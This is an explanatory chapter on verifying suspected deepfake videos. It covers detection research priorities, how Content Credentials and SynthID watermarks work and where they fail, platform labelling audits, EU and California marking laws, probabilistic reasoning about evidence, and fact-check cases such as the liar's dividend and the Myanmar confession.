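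### Did researchers prepare for the wrong threat?

Face-based detectors are so common partly because of what researchers expected fakes to look like. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that from 2017 to 2019 the field organised itself around one fear, that a face-swapped or talking-head video of a public figure would swing an election or destroy trust in video evidence.

Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 389 addressed a specific threat:

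| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned voices and other audio | 111 | 28.5% |
| Intimate images that people make of classmates, colleagues or acquaintances | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spreading through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live fakes during calls | 0 | 0% |

The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child sexual abuse imagery, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Fake sexual images affected more than 500 South Korean schools in 2024, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. An employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024.

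Raza gives three reasons why research hasn't focused on where the harm occurs. Reviewers can easily compare a new method with older ones on the established collections of celebrity faces. Researchers can't collect or share abuse images as they do those collections. One fake of a president attracts more press coverage and funding than thousands of private cases. Raza wants more work on detecting cloned voices during phone calls, on finding intimate fakes on people's own devices without exposing them to others, and on protection within messaging apps.

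The paper count is a rough measure of research effort. Raza's keyword search found little from security conferences, where some of the missing work may have appeared. The 71% figure excludes 49 papers that address no specific threat, and including them lowers it to 63%. Neither point is nearly enough to explain why the search found only one paper on intimate images.

A more serious objection is that better detection wouldn't prevent much of this harm. A fake nude humiliates a student even if everyone knows it is fake, so a tool that correctly labels it synthetic does little for her, though it might help a platform find and remove copies. Detection is more useful against fraud, where the victim would stop if warned in time.

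Fact-checkers' recent work is another test of Raza's argument. AI-related checks have tripled as a share of Full Fact's output, and Wojciak and anlen describe a sharp rise in suspected AI videos in 2025, especially after the release of Veo 3 and Sora 2. They think false claims that genuine footage is AI-generated are rising even faster. This counts against the claim that the predicted threat never arrived. Public misinformation with synthetic video has become routine, even if no single clip has decided an election, and most of it came after 2024.

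However, the kind of video involved supports Raza. The videos of the Gosport crowd, the treadmill accident, the saluting veteran and the invented Brazilian voters were all synthetic, and none of their subjects was a public figure. A detector built to recognise celebrities' faces would help little with any of them. Fact-checkers' figures also can't show whether public or private harm is larger, because fact-checkers choose from what circulates in public and don't see private cases, such as a phone call to a grandmother that uses a cloned voice.

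## Provenance: what credentials and watermarks can prove

A detector estimates where a clip came from by examining its pictures or sound. Many cameras and AI generators now make checking easier by recording a file's origin when they create it. Some attach Content Credentials, signed information about the file's origin and edits. Some generators put a visible or hidden mark, called a watermark, in the picture or sound itself.

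Credentials and watermarks are evidence of a video's provenance, not of its truth. If a phone had signed the library clip, the signature would be valid even with the false November caption, and even if the resident had hired an actor to play the mayor.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The process has four steps:

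1. **Capture or generation.** A camera, phone or AI generator makes the file and writes statements about it, such as the device, the time and whether AI was involved.
2. **Signing.** Software computes a hash of the file's contents, adds it to the statements and signs them with a secret key. The signed package is called a manifest.
3. **Editing.** A compatible editing program adds a new manifest that lists the changes and refers to the old one. Other programs delete the manifest or leave one whose hash no longer matches the file.
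4. **Verification.** A program called a validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted ones.

The signer is usually the company that made the device or software, and the person who filmed the scene may not appear in the record. A certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to that company. A checker who accepts that a Pixel phone recorded the library clip is therefore trusting Google to have built a phone that signs only what its camera records. Neither Google nor the certificate authority knows whether the man outside the library is the mayor. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), verification can show that a signed statement hasn't changed, but it can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that a scene is true.

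The hash also makes credentials fragile. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that any recompression or format conversion invalidates it, even if the picture looks the same. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which link a changed copy to its manifest through a watermark or a fingerprint of how the picture looks. These survive such changes better, but an attacker can craft a different picture with a matching fingerprint, which then gets linked to the first picture's history.

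### How hidden watermarks work

A watermark can be invisible to people but readable by software. In a simplified example, a secret key produces a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. The generator makes the +1 pixels one brightness level lighter, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the −1 pixels one level darker. To read the mark, software with the same key subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. This average is about 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one.

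If the picture has $N$ pixels, its brightness has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the surviving pattern has a strength of $a$ levels, the mark stands out from chance by

$$z = \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. A high-definition frame has 2,073,600 pixels, so with $\sigma = 50$ and $a = 1$, $z$ is about 29. Cropping the frame to a quarter of its area halves that to 14, which is still unmistakable if the software can line up the pattern. If compression erases 90% of the pattern's strength, $z$ falls to 2.9, which is too close to chance for a tool that checks millions of files.

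SynthID, from Google DeepMind, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. For images, one network adds the watermark and another detects it. The watermark is spread across the whole picture, so a cropped piece may still contain it.

Whoever controls the detection software decides who can check for a watermark. Google and OpenAI both use SynthID, but Google's Gemini app recognises only content from Google's AI tools, and OpenAI's Verify tool recognises only content from OpenAI's. A checker who doesn't know which generator made a clip has to try both. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini accepts videos under 90 seconds and allows about ten video checks a day. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) says SynthID can help expert users, which seems fair given these restrictions.

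Copying affects credentials and watermarks differently.

| What happens to the file | Content Credentials | Hidden watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone makes an exact copy | Stay valid | Stays readable |
| A platform recompresses it | Stop matching, and often disappear | Usually stays readable |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Disappear | Often stays readable |
| Someone edits it many times | Stay valid only if every program updates them | May become unreadable |

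Credentials can record the device used, the time and a list of edits. A watermark usually reveals little more than whose tool made or changed the file.

### OpenAI's Verify tool and the bear video

OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT and its other tools would also carry SynthID marks, and released a public preview of Verify. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that the company extended the marks to audio on 31 July, and its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October. Verify (OpenAI) accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but doesn't list video among its supported files.

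Fact-checkers can get around this by uploading a still. On 30 September an X account posted a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes uploading a thumbnail from the video to Verify, which found a SynthID mark. Hive's detector also rated a nine-second clip 92.7% likely to be AI-generated.

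Lead Stories concluded that someone had made the video with OpenAI's tools, but the mark shows only that those tools made or processed the thumbnail. Someone could have generated a picture in ChatGPT and animated it with another company's software. The video would still be fake, but its attribution to OpenAI would be incomplete. Someone could also have used ChatGPT to retouch a frame from a real video. The detector's score makes that less likely, and testing several frames from different parts of the video would strengthen the case.

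### Does a mark mean that a clip is synthetic?

A SynthID mark is strong evidence that a particular company's AI tool handled a file, but the tool may have changed very little. Google says a mark means its models created or edited all or part of the image or video.

Suppose a driver films a real crash at night, brightens the video with an AI tool that adds a mark, and posts the result. The mark correctly indicates that AI was used, and the claim that the crash happened is also true. But as with the enhanced frame from Minneapolis, the video may show the wrong number plate even if it accurately shows which car crossed the line.

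The mark alone doesn't show how much the tool changed. Gemini lists the parts of a video in which it detected SynthID, but the mark may not be present throughout those parts. Google warns that a very small edit may not carry a detectable mark. A check could therefore detect the mark in a video that was harmlessly brightened but miss an edit that changed a single digit.

When most clips are genuine, even a low rate of AI enhancement can leave many real clips among the marked ones. Suppose there are 1,000 clips from a disaster, of which 100 are synthetic and 40 of those carry a readable mark. If people have enhanced 2% of the 900 genuine clips with a tool that adds marks, another 18 clips would carry one. Real footage would then make up 31% of the 58 marked clips.

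Someone could discredit a genuine video by running it through an AI tool and circulating the marked copy. The best response is to look for an earlier or sharper copy and compare the two. If an unmarked copy has detail that the marked one lacks, the marked one probably came from it. Fact-checkers can then report that the footage is genuine and that this copy has been enhanced.

### Does a missing mark mean that a clip is genuine?

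Suppose a clip is equally likely to be synthetic or genuine, 40% of synthetic clips carry a readable mark, and no genuine ones do. The checker looks for a mark and finds none. The probability that the clip is synthetic is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.375$$

It has fallen only from 50% to 37.5%, because 60% of synthetic clips would have given the same result.

The 40% is an invented figure, but it is easy to see how a real one could be that low. A mark helps only if the generator added it, it survived copying and the checker used the right reader. If the chances of these are 80%, 75% and two in three, the chance of finding a mark is

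$$0.8 \times 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.4$$

Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. If 10% of deliberate fakes carry a readable mark, finding none lowers the probability that a video is a deliberate fake from 50% to just 47%.

Google overstates what a negative result proves. Its help page says that if Gemini detects no SynthID mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the image or video, but further down it says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful and says that a file may test negative because it predates the marks, comes from an unsupported product, or has a mark damaged by compression, cropping or editing.

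A missing mark can be useful evidence when the question is narrower. Suppose someone accuses a photographer of making a picture in ChatGPT last week and presents a file said to be the original download. If 98% of such downloads carry a readable mark, finding no mark divides the odds that the accusation is true by 50. The picture could still have come from another generator.

### Do valid credentials make footage authentic?

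Valid credentials don't prove that a video shows what people say it shows, since a real recording can have a false caption or feature a hired actor. A valid record of a camera capture doesn't rule out synthetic footage either, because someone can play a generated clip on a monitor and film it with a phone that signs its videos.

The signing process can also fail. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the security of C2PA's specifications and the software that uses them. In one of its examples, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator, Adobe Inspect, still reported the signature as valid, while another, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, and C2PA's rules don't require validators to check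 whether a certificate has been revoked.

Two other weaknesses affect the details that a checker would most like to know:

- **Place.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location outside the signed part of a photo. C2PA allows this so that people can remove private information. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photo, and a validator displayed the false one without a warning.
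- **Time.** The signature doesn't cover the separate timestamp that records when the signing happened, so someone can replace it without detection. A person who recycles old footage would want exactly this, because a new timestamp could make the clip look recent.

A valid record can also become invalid. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. An expired certificate can cause this kind of failure, so "invalid" doesn't always mean that someone tampered with the file. Gemini can also reject credentials because the software that wrote them had a bug, or because they come from a product that C2PA hasn't certified.

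Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. They are right if relying on it means treating a valid signature as proof. But valid camera credentials are still good evidence that a camera recorded something, because few forgers will bother to extract a camera's signature when writing a false caption is easier. The analysis covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specifications. Version 2.5, which C2PA released in October 2026, may have fixed some of the problems.

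Credentials may be most useful for disproving false captions. If the passenger's phone had signed the 2020 video of the swaying train from Huelva, and the record had survived, anyone could have seen that the clip was years older than the crash at Urda.

### Are files without credentials suspect?

Most genuine footage has no credentials, because most cameras and phones don't write them. Leica introduced a camera that writes them in 2023, and Sony, Canon and Nikon followed, though Nikon suspended its service after the signing flaw was discovered. Google's Pixel phones and some Vivo phones also sign pictures. As of mid-2026, no dedicated camera had passed C2PA's certification programme, so some validators may not accept even a genuine signature from these cameras as trusted.

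Suppose that 2% of genuine clips reach a checker with valid camera credentials and that no synthetic ones do. If a clip is equally likely to be genuine or synthetic, finding no credentials raises the probability that it is synthetic from 50% to 50.5%. If 60% of genuine clips arrived with credentials, the probability would rise to 71%. Missing credentials may therefore be stronger evidence in future than they are now.

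Even then, treating videos without credentials as suspicious would be unfair to people with older phones and to witnesses who remove the data because it could help someone trace them. It would also help people who want to deny real events, since anyone can strip the credentials from a genuine video and then point out that it has none.

A missing record is more informative when the video would be expected to have one. If a news agency signs all its originals and a supposed original from that agency arrives unsigned, the checker should ask the agency why. When a clip from social media has no record, the most likely explanation is that a platform removed it.

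### What platforms keep and show

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how four platforms handle provenance information. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. All but two carried machine-readable signs of their origin. On 21 September 2026 the researchers uploaded the files from empty accounts, and 24 hours later checked which posts had an automatic AI label.

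| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| **All four** | **36 of 59** | **61%** |

Every platform labelled everything from Gemini. TikTok and YouTube labelled nothing from OpenAI, although both say they read C2PA data. The test included at most one image and one video from each tool, so it can reveal gaps but can't measure a platform's success rate precisely.

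An earlier audit by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise, found that YouTube labelled about half of the test uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. Labelling has probably improved since then, but the two tests used different AI tools, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but those that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read seemed to survive. This supports the case for watermarks, at least after a single upload. TikTok also wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files as Content Credentials, so a copy reposted elsewhere could still carry the label.

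Labels are less common on deepfakes, the posts that matter most. The researchers collected 10,722 posts, mainly by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by eye. The posts they judged to be deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and only 33% had a label from the platform. The researchers used EU law's broader definition of "deepfake", which covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. They also counted convincing fakes made without AI, which a platform that looks only for AI signals would miss. They probably missed the most convincing fakes, which may also be unlabelled.

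Viewers may miss some labels on Instagram and YouTube because they appear only in a post's description, which takes one or two taps to open. Partial labelling can also mislead people. Rijsbosch and colleagues review user studies, some of which found that labels can make people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label. A checker makes the same mistake by treating a missing watermark as proof that a clip is genuine.

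### Marking duties in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. A July amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to do the same for systems already on the market. The requirement now applies to both old and new systems, but it is too early to know how many companies comply. The platform audit took place before the December deadline.

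People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out that the amendment did not delay this duty, and that nobody has to label content from before 2 August. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so many people who post fakes have no duty under the Act to label them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists labelling as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create, but doesn't directly require it.

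A voluntary code explains how to meet the AI Act's duties. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). By 18 November, the code had 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Runway and Luma, two of the generators in the platform audit, weren't on the list, but the legal duty doesn't depend on signing.

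California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and give the public a detection tool. At first the law covered only services with more than a million monthly users. Another law, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September and changed some of the other duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

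AB 853, which amended the Act in 2025, sets two more dates. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check whether the content they distribute carries provenance data in a widely adopted format (California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*). From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in the state must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record (BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*). Because the disclosure will be optional for users and available only on new devices, plenty of genuine footage will still have no credentials after 2028.

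## Verdict: how much evidence it takes to call a video fake or genuine

A checker may finish these tests with two detector scores, a hidden watermark in one frame and a news search that found nothing. The checker then has to turn them into a verdict, the published conclusion with its stated degree of certainty. Likelihood ratios help because the ratios for unrelated findings can be multiplied. If the odds that a clip is synthetic start at 1 to 4, two such findings, with ratios of 9 and 5, raise the odds to 45 to 4, a probability of 92%.

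On 28 October 2026 an X account posted a video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing in a red dress, with a caption claiming it wasn't AI. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that one detector, Hive, rated it 87.5% likely to be AI-generated and another, Sightengine, as high as 99%. The video had appeared on Instagram twelve days earlier with AI disclaimers.

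The disclaimers are the best evidence here, because people rarely label a genuine video of someone dancing as AI-generated. They are also independent of the detectors, since something in the picture that might fool a detector would not make someone add a label. Removing each finding in turn shows how much the verdict depends on it. The disclaimers support the verdict even without the detector scores, but the scores alone come from two tools that may make the same mistakes.

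### Counting one trace twice

Multiplying is only correct if the findings are unrelated once the checker has assumed that the clip is synthetic, or that it is genuine. For two findings $A$ and $B$ in general, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{synthetic})}{P(A \mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(B \mid A,\ \text{synthetic})}{P(B \mid A,\ \text{genuine})}$$

The second fraction measures what $B$ adds for someone who already knows $A$.

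Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026) gives two reasons for its verdict on a clip of a flood destroying a village street. A detector rated the clip 97.2% likely to be AI-generated, and the clip had several visible glitches, which may be what the detector picked up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector flags 80% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and that checkers see glitches in 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips. A flag is then 8 times as likely on a fake as on a genuine clip, and a glitch is 6 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives 48, but that assumes the two signs are independent. Heavy compression smears edges, which can both trigger the detector and look like glitches. If checkers see glitches in 70% of the flagged fakes and 60% of the flagged genuine clips, the glitches add a ratio of only 70/60, or about 1.2, and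 the combined ratio is about 9.3. For a clip that started with a 20% chance of being synthetic, the incorrect ratio of 48 gives a 92% chance, and the correct ratio of 9.3 gives 70%.

Checkers rarely have figures like these, but they can ask whether one innocent cause could have produced both findings. Compression could explain both a glitch and a detector score, but not an AI disclaimer. The same question applies to sources outside the video. Five news sites that copied one agency count as one source, and two people who only saw the clip online don't count as witnesses to the event.

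### What 112 fact-checks relied on

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, from Full Fact and the University of Westminster, counted the kinds of evidence in 112 of Full Fact's own checks from 1 January 2025 to 31 March 2026 that raised the possibility of AI involvement. They searched the site for words such as "AI" and "artificial", watched for new articles, consulted internal records and removed irrelevant results by hand. Most of the checks concern video or images, some concern audio alone, and two concern text from chatbots.

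| Kind of evidence | Checks | Strong when | Weak when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glitches | 68 (61%) | No camera or editing fault could cause them | Compression, a shadow or a cut could cause them |
| Mismatch with verified reality | 63 (56%) | Verified footage shows the same moment | The two recordings may show different moments |
| No credible corroboration | 60 (54%) | The event would certainly have made news | Few people would have noticed the event |
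| Resemblance to past fakes | 47 (42%) | Voice, layout and script all match | Only the topic matches |
| Watermarks | 36 (32%) | The mark comes from a generator | The tool may only have edited the clip |
| Testimony from those concerned | 32 (29%) | They know the facts and have little reason to lie | The footage embarrasses them |
| Experts | 19 (17%) | They use a better copy or a new method | They rerun the same detectors |
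| Track record of the account | 18 (16%) | It has posted many similar fakes | It reposts all kinds of material |
| Admission by the account | 11 (10%) | It made the clip | It only shared the clip |

The counts add up to 354, so an average check used just over three kinds of evidence. They show how often checkers relied on each kind, but not how often it misled them. Full Fact doesn't publish every investigation and may drop those that are inconclusive or find nothing wrong, so the sample contains hardly any of the genuine clips needed to measure false positives. The last two columns are a judgement and don't come from the study.

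**Glitches** vary most in value as evidence. One picture supposedly showed Iranian soldiers escorting US servicemen away from a crashed bomber, but one soldier had three hands, which a compression fault wouldn't produce. By contrast, odd movements in a video of Donald Trump led to claims that it was a deepfake. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* cites an analysis by Hany Farid that attributed the movements to morph cuts, an editing effect that blends two shots to hide the join. Someone had edited the video, but the odd movements weren't evidence that AI had generated Trump.

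**Missing corroboration** is stronger evidence that an event was invented when a real one would be more likely to be reported. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Trump With Blond Giants Does NOT Show Real Event* (2026) cites the lack of news reports about the president meeting giants in a cave. If established outlets would cover a real event 99% of the time, finding no coverage multiplies the odds that the event is invented by about 100. If they would cover a flooded lane in a remote village 30% of the time, finding none multiplies the odds by only 1.4. Full Fact used this reasoning well in a check of a claim that Iran had shot down a satellite, pointing out that such an attack would probably have left debris that companies and governments could detect.

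Checkers can easily count a video's **resemblance to past fakes** twice. Full Fact saw many videos about invented fines and restrictions, with similar voiceovers and backgrounds. A checker who recognises this pattern in a new video should start with higher odds that it is fake. If they then list the resemblance as separate evidence, they raise the odds twice for the same reason.

Watermarks gave the strongest evidence, according to Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues. Of the 36 watermarks, 18 came from Google's Gemini, and 13 of those could be detected only with SynthID software. Four came from Grok and three from Sora. However, eight were written disclaimers or user names that didn't identify a tool, which makes them closer to admissions. One came from InShot, a video-editing app, and people also use such apps on real footage.

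Testimony was often a company's denial. Cadbury's denial that it sells an "Eid egg" is much better evidence than a politician's denial of an embarrassing recording, because Cadbury knows what it sells and would have no obvious reason to hide a product from its customers. Experts had particular trouble with audio.

### False, but not necessarily AI

In 33 of the 112 checks, Full Fact said unequivocally that AI was involved. In another 13, it said "almost certainly" or something similar. In the other 66, it used weaker words, such as "likely" or "possible", or didn't assess the likelihood of AI. Firm conclusions are probably even rarer across all the clips Full Fact investigates, since it may not publish inconclusive investigations.

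Yet all 112 items were false or misleading in some way. A checker can refute a video about a £750 fine for using the heating after 9 p.m. by showing that no such fine exists, without knowing how the video was made. The study rated only 46 of the items as having substantive potential to cause specific harms. In 24 of the others, too few people seemed to believe the claim. Proving that AI was involved in a clip like that may not be worth several more days of work.

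The verdict therefore has to make clear which question it answers. Lead Stories' *Video Claiming Florida School Bus Beating Of 'Lily Trejo' By 'Jake Lynch'* (2026) concludes that a video is partially AI-generated, that the names in it are unverified, and that its photos come from unrelated cases. This would make a clumsy headline, but it is much more informative than "fake" because it leaves open whether any child was attacked.

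A verdict of "genuine" has the same problem, as a leaked video about Cypriot politicians showed in January 2026. Fact Check Cyprus was "almost 100 per cent certain" that no AI was involved (Cyprus Mail, 2026), but according to Politis, this finding didn't rule out editing or selective cuts. A reader who remembers only the percentage will think the fact-checkers vouched for the whole video.

### How certain is certain enough?

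The evidence a verdict needs depends partly on the cost of a mistake. Let $C_g$ be the harm from calling a genuine video fake, and $C_f$ the harm from failing to call a fake one fake. Calling the video fake does less harm on average than staying silent if the probability $p$ that it is fake satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_g}{C_g + C_f}$$

Suppose a clip shows soldiers shooting prisoners, and calling it fake when it is genuine would do 19 times as much harm as leaving it unlabelled when it is fake. The checker should then be at least 95% sure the clip is fake before saying so. For a clip of a philanthropist dancing, the two harms are closer, so a lower threshold is defensible as long as the wording of the verdict reflects the lower certainty.

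The starting odds matter as well. To reach 95% confidence that a clip is fake, the findings need a combined ratio of 19 if the clip was equally likely to be fake or genuine at the start, and 361 if it had only a 5% chance of being fake. The investigator Tal Hagin makes the same point in Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026). He holds each claim to "a proportional standard of evidence", so he would want much more proof to call a video AI-generated if it came from an official government account than if it were a random TikTok.

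Words such as "likely" also need to mean the same thing each time. A newsroom can record its verdicts and later count how many were wrong. If 20 of every 100 "almost certainly" verdicts were wrong, the newsroom should have written "probably".

### MiniVer-V and the option of no verdict

Sometimes the evidence isn't enough for any verdict, but software tends to give one anyway. Chen, Kong and Cai (2026), in *MiniVer-V*, tested this on 195 short videos, mostly from the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu. An annotator wrote down each video's main claim and checked it against the video and web search results. The evidence supported 97 claims, refuted 39 and was insufficient for 59 (30.3%).

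Chen and colleagues ask two questions about each video:

- Does the claim match what the video shows and what people say in it?
- Is the claim true?

The researchers give the example of a real flood video with a claim that names the wrong city and year. The claim seems to match because the video shows a flood, but it is false. In one test, they withheld all web results from the model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found that consistency with the video was rarely enough to establish that a claim was true. Of the 195 claims, the model judged 134 consistent with their videos but answered "insufficient" on the truth of 153.

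The evidence for each video consists of about 28 short texts on average, which are descriptions of frames, pieces of the transcript and search results. The selection method works like this:

1. The model scores every text for relevance and keeps up to ten, including some from the video and some from the web.
2. It adds them one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and after each one judges whether it has enough for a verdict.
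3. It stops adding when it is at least 80% confident that it does.
4. It removes any text it can do without, then answers both questions.
5. If it runs out of texts before it has enough, it returns "insufficient".

The main measure is Macro-F1. For each of the three answers, precision $P$ is the share of the times the model gave that answer when it was right, and recall $R$ is the share of the videos with that correct answer that it found. They combine into

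$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three $F_1$ values, so a model can't score well by ignoring the less common answers. With selected evidence, the model answered "insufficient" 61 times and was right 23 times, while the correct answer was "insufficient" in 59 cases. $P$ is therefore 23/61, $R$ is 23/59 and $F_1$ is 0.383. $F_1$ is 0.660 for "supported" and 0.486 for "refuted", so macro-F1 is 0.510.

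| | All evidence | Selected, without step 5 | Selected, with step 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts used per video | 27.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.510 |
| Videos judged correctly, of 195 | 111 | 102 | 106 |
| Insufficient cases recognised, of 59 | 15 | 12 | 23 |

Using the selected evidence worked about as well as using all of it, with a sixth of the material. Both scores are low, however. Answering "supported" for every video would give a Macro-F1 of 0.22 and get 97 videos right, only 14 fewer than the model given all the evidence. When that model answered "refuted", it was wrong 27 times out of 51.

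Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably do better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.586 with all the evidence and 0.559 with selected evidence. The system also cut every text to its first 150 characters, which may have held the models back.

Abstaining improved the results modestly. With step 5, the model identified 11 more of the insufficient cases but got 7 fewer of the others right. Compared with using all the evidence, it reduced wrong "supported" or "refuted" verdicts from 69 to 51, which is useful if a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict. The model still labelled 30 of the 59 insufficient cases "supported", usually because it judged too early that it had enough evidence. A simpler rule, which changed any verdict with under 80% confidence to "insufficient", worked about as well.

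It can be hard to judge whether sources are independent, as one of the paper's success stories shows. The claim was that a Sydney entrepreneur had used ChatGPT and AlphaFold to create a drug that halved his dog's tumour. The model chose a garbled piece of transcript and three web results as evidence, and correctly answered "supported". Chen and colleagues call the three results independent confirmations, but all three might be based on the owner's account. If so, they count as only one source for the most important part of the claim.

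Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the web results may also include fact-checks of the same video. A model that finds one can copy its verdict, so the test may overstate how well the model weighs evidence. Few of the test's clips have a claim that contradicts the footage, because the annotators wrote the claims after watching the videos.

### The liar's dividend

A wrong verdict of "fake" can help someone escape responsibility for a real act. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this the liar's dividend, the advantage that liars gain when the existence of deepfakes makes it easier to deny something true. Their argument has roughly four premises:

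1. Convincing fakes exist, and the public knows it.
2. People who know this are readier to doubt a genuine recording.
3. A guilty person can exploit the doubt with a cheap denial.
4. Enough people believe the denial, or stop trying to decide, for the person to avoid the consequences.

So warning people about deepfakes can backfire. Jotwell's review of the article quotes the prediction that "a skeptical public will be primed to doubt the authenticity" of real recordings.

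The first three premises are hard to dispute. Some of the doubt is reasonable, because a video is weaker evidence when anyone can generate one. The fourth premise is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of evidence.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real political scandal through text or video, then read a hypothetical response from the politician, which was a false denial, an apology or no comment. The false denials raised support for the politician, across party lines, more than apologising or staying silent did. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They didn't reduce general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check could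 wipe out the politician's gain.

These results are evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that video stops being persuasive as soon as people hear about deepfakes. People might react differently now, because the experiments predate Sora 2 and Veo 3, and viewers who have since seen hundreds of convincing generated clips may find a denial more believable. A survey also measures the effect of one denial on one occasion, whereas a politician can repeat it for months with the help of friendly media.

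A Nigerian case from February 2026 fits the definition closely. Senator Adams Oshiomhole's media team dismissed a video of him massaging a woman's feet as AI-generated. The Whistler's *Viral Oshiomhole Foot-Massage Video Not AI-Generated* notes that the team offered no forensic analysis, metadata or outside expert to support this. The woman posted that the video "wasn't AI", according to *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* by the fact-checking organisation Dubawa. Dubawa also had the video scanned and consulted its own multimedia experts, who thought a hidden camera had recorded it.

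Dubawa found insufficient evidence of AI and cautiously called the video "likely real". Its headline makes a much stronger claim, because "lied" is accurate only if the video is genuine and the senator's side knew it. The woman's statement supports the video being genuine, but a reader who sees only the headline would not know that the verdict was "likely".

### The Myanmar confession

In March 2021, weeks after the coup in Myanmar, the military's television channel Myawaddy broadcast a video of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had given Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader, silk, food, US dollars and gold bars. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many viewers concluded that the video was a deepfake. Later charges built on his statement, according to WITNESS (2021).

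The evidence that Phyo Min Thein's video confession was a deepfake looked strong. The picture had odd artefacts around the face. Online detectors put the chance of a deepfake above 90%, according to a summary of Gregory's *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*. People who had met him, including a journalist who had interviewed him, said the voice didn't sound like his (KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?*).

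A bad recording of a frightened man could explain all three findings. Compression can distort a face and confuse a detector, and poor sound can make a familiar voice seem strange. Fear and reading from a script would also change how a prisoner speaks. Together, the findings are therefore much weaker evidence of a deepfake than they seem, and none of them rules out a genuine video.

In Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS says that digital manipulation was unlikely. He thought a forced confession was more likely, with others probably dictating what the prisoner said. His caution is appropriate because no outsider could examine the original recording or speak freely to the prisoner.

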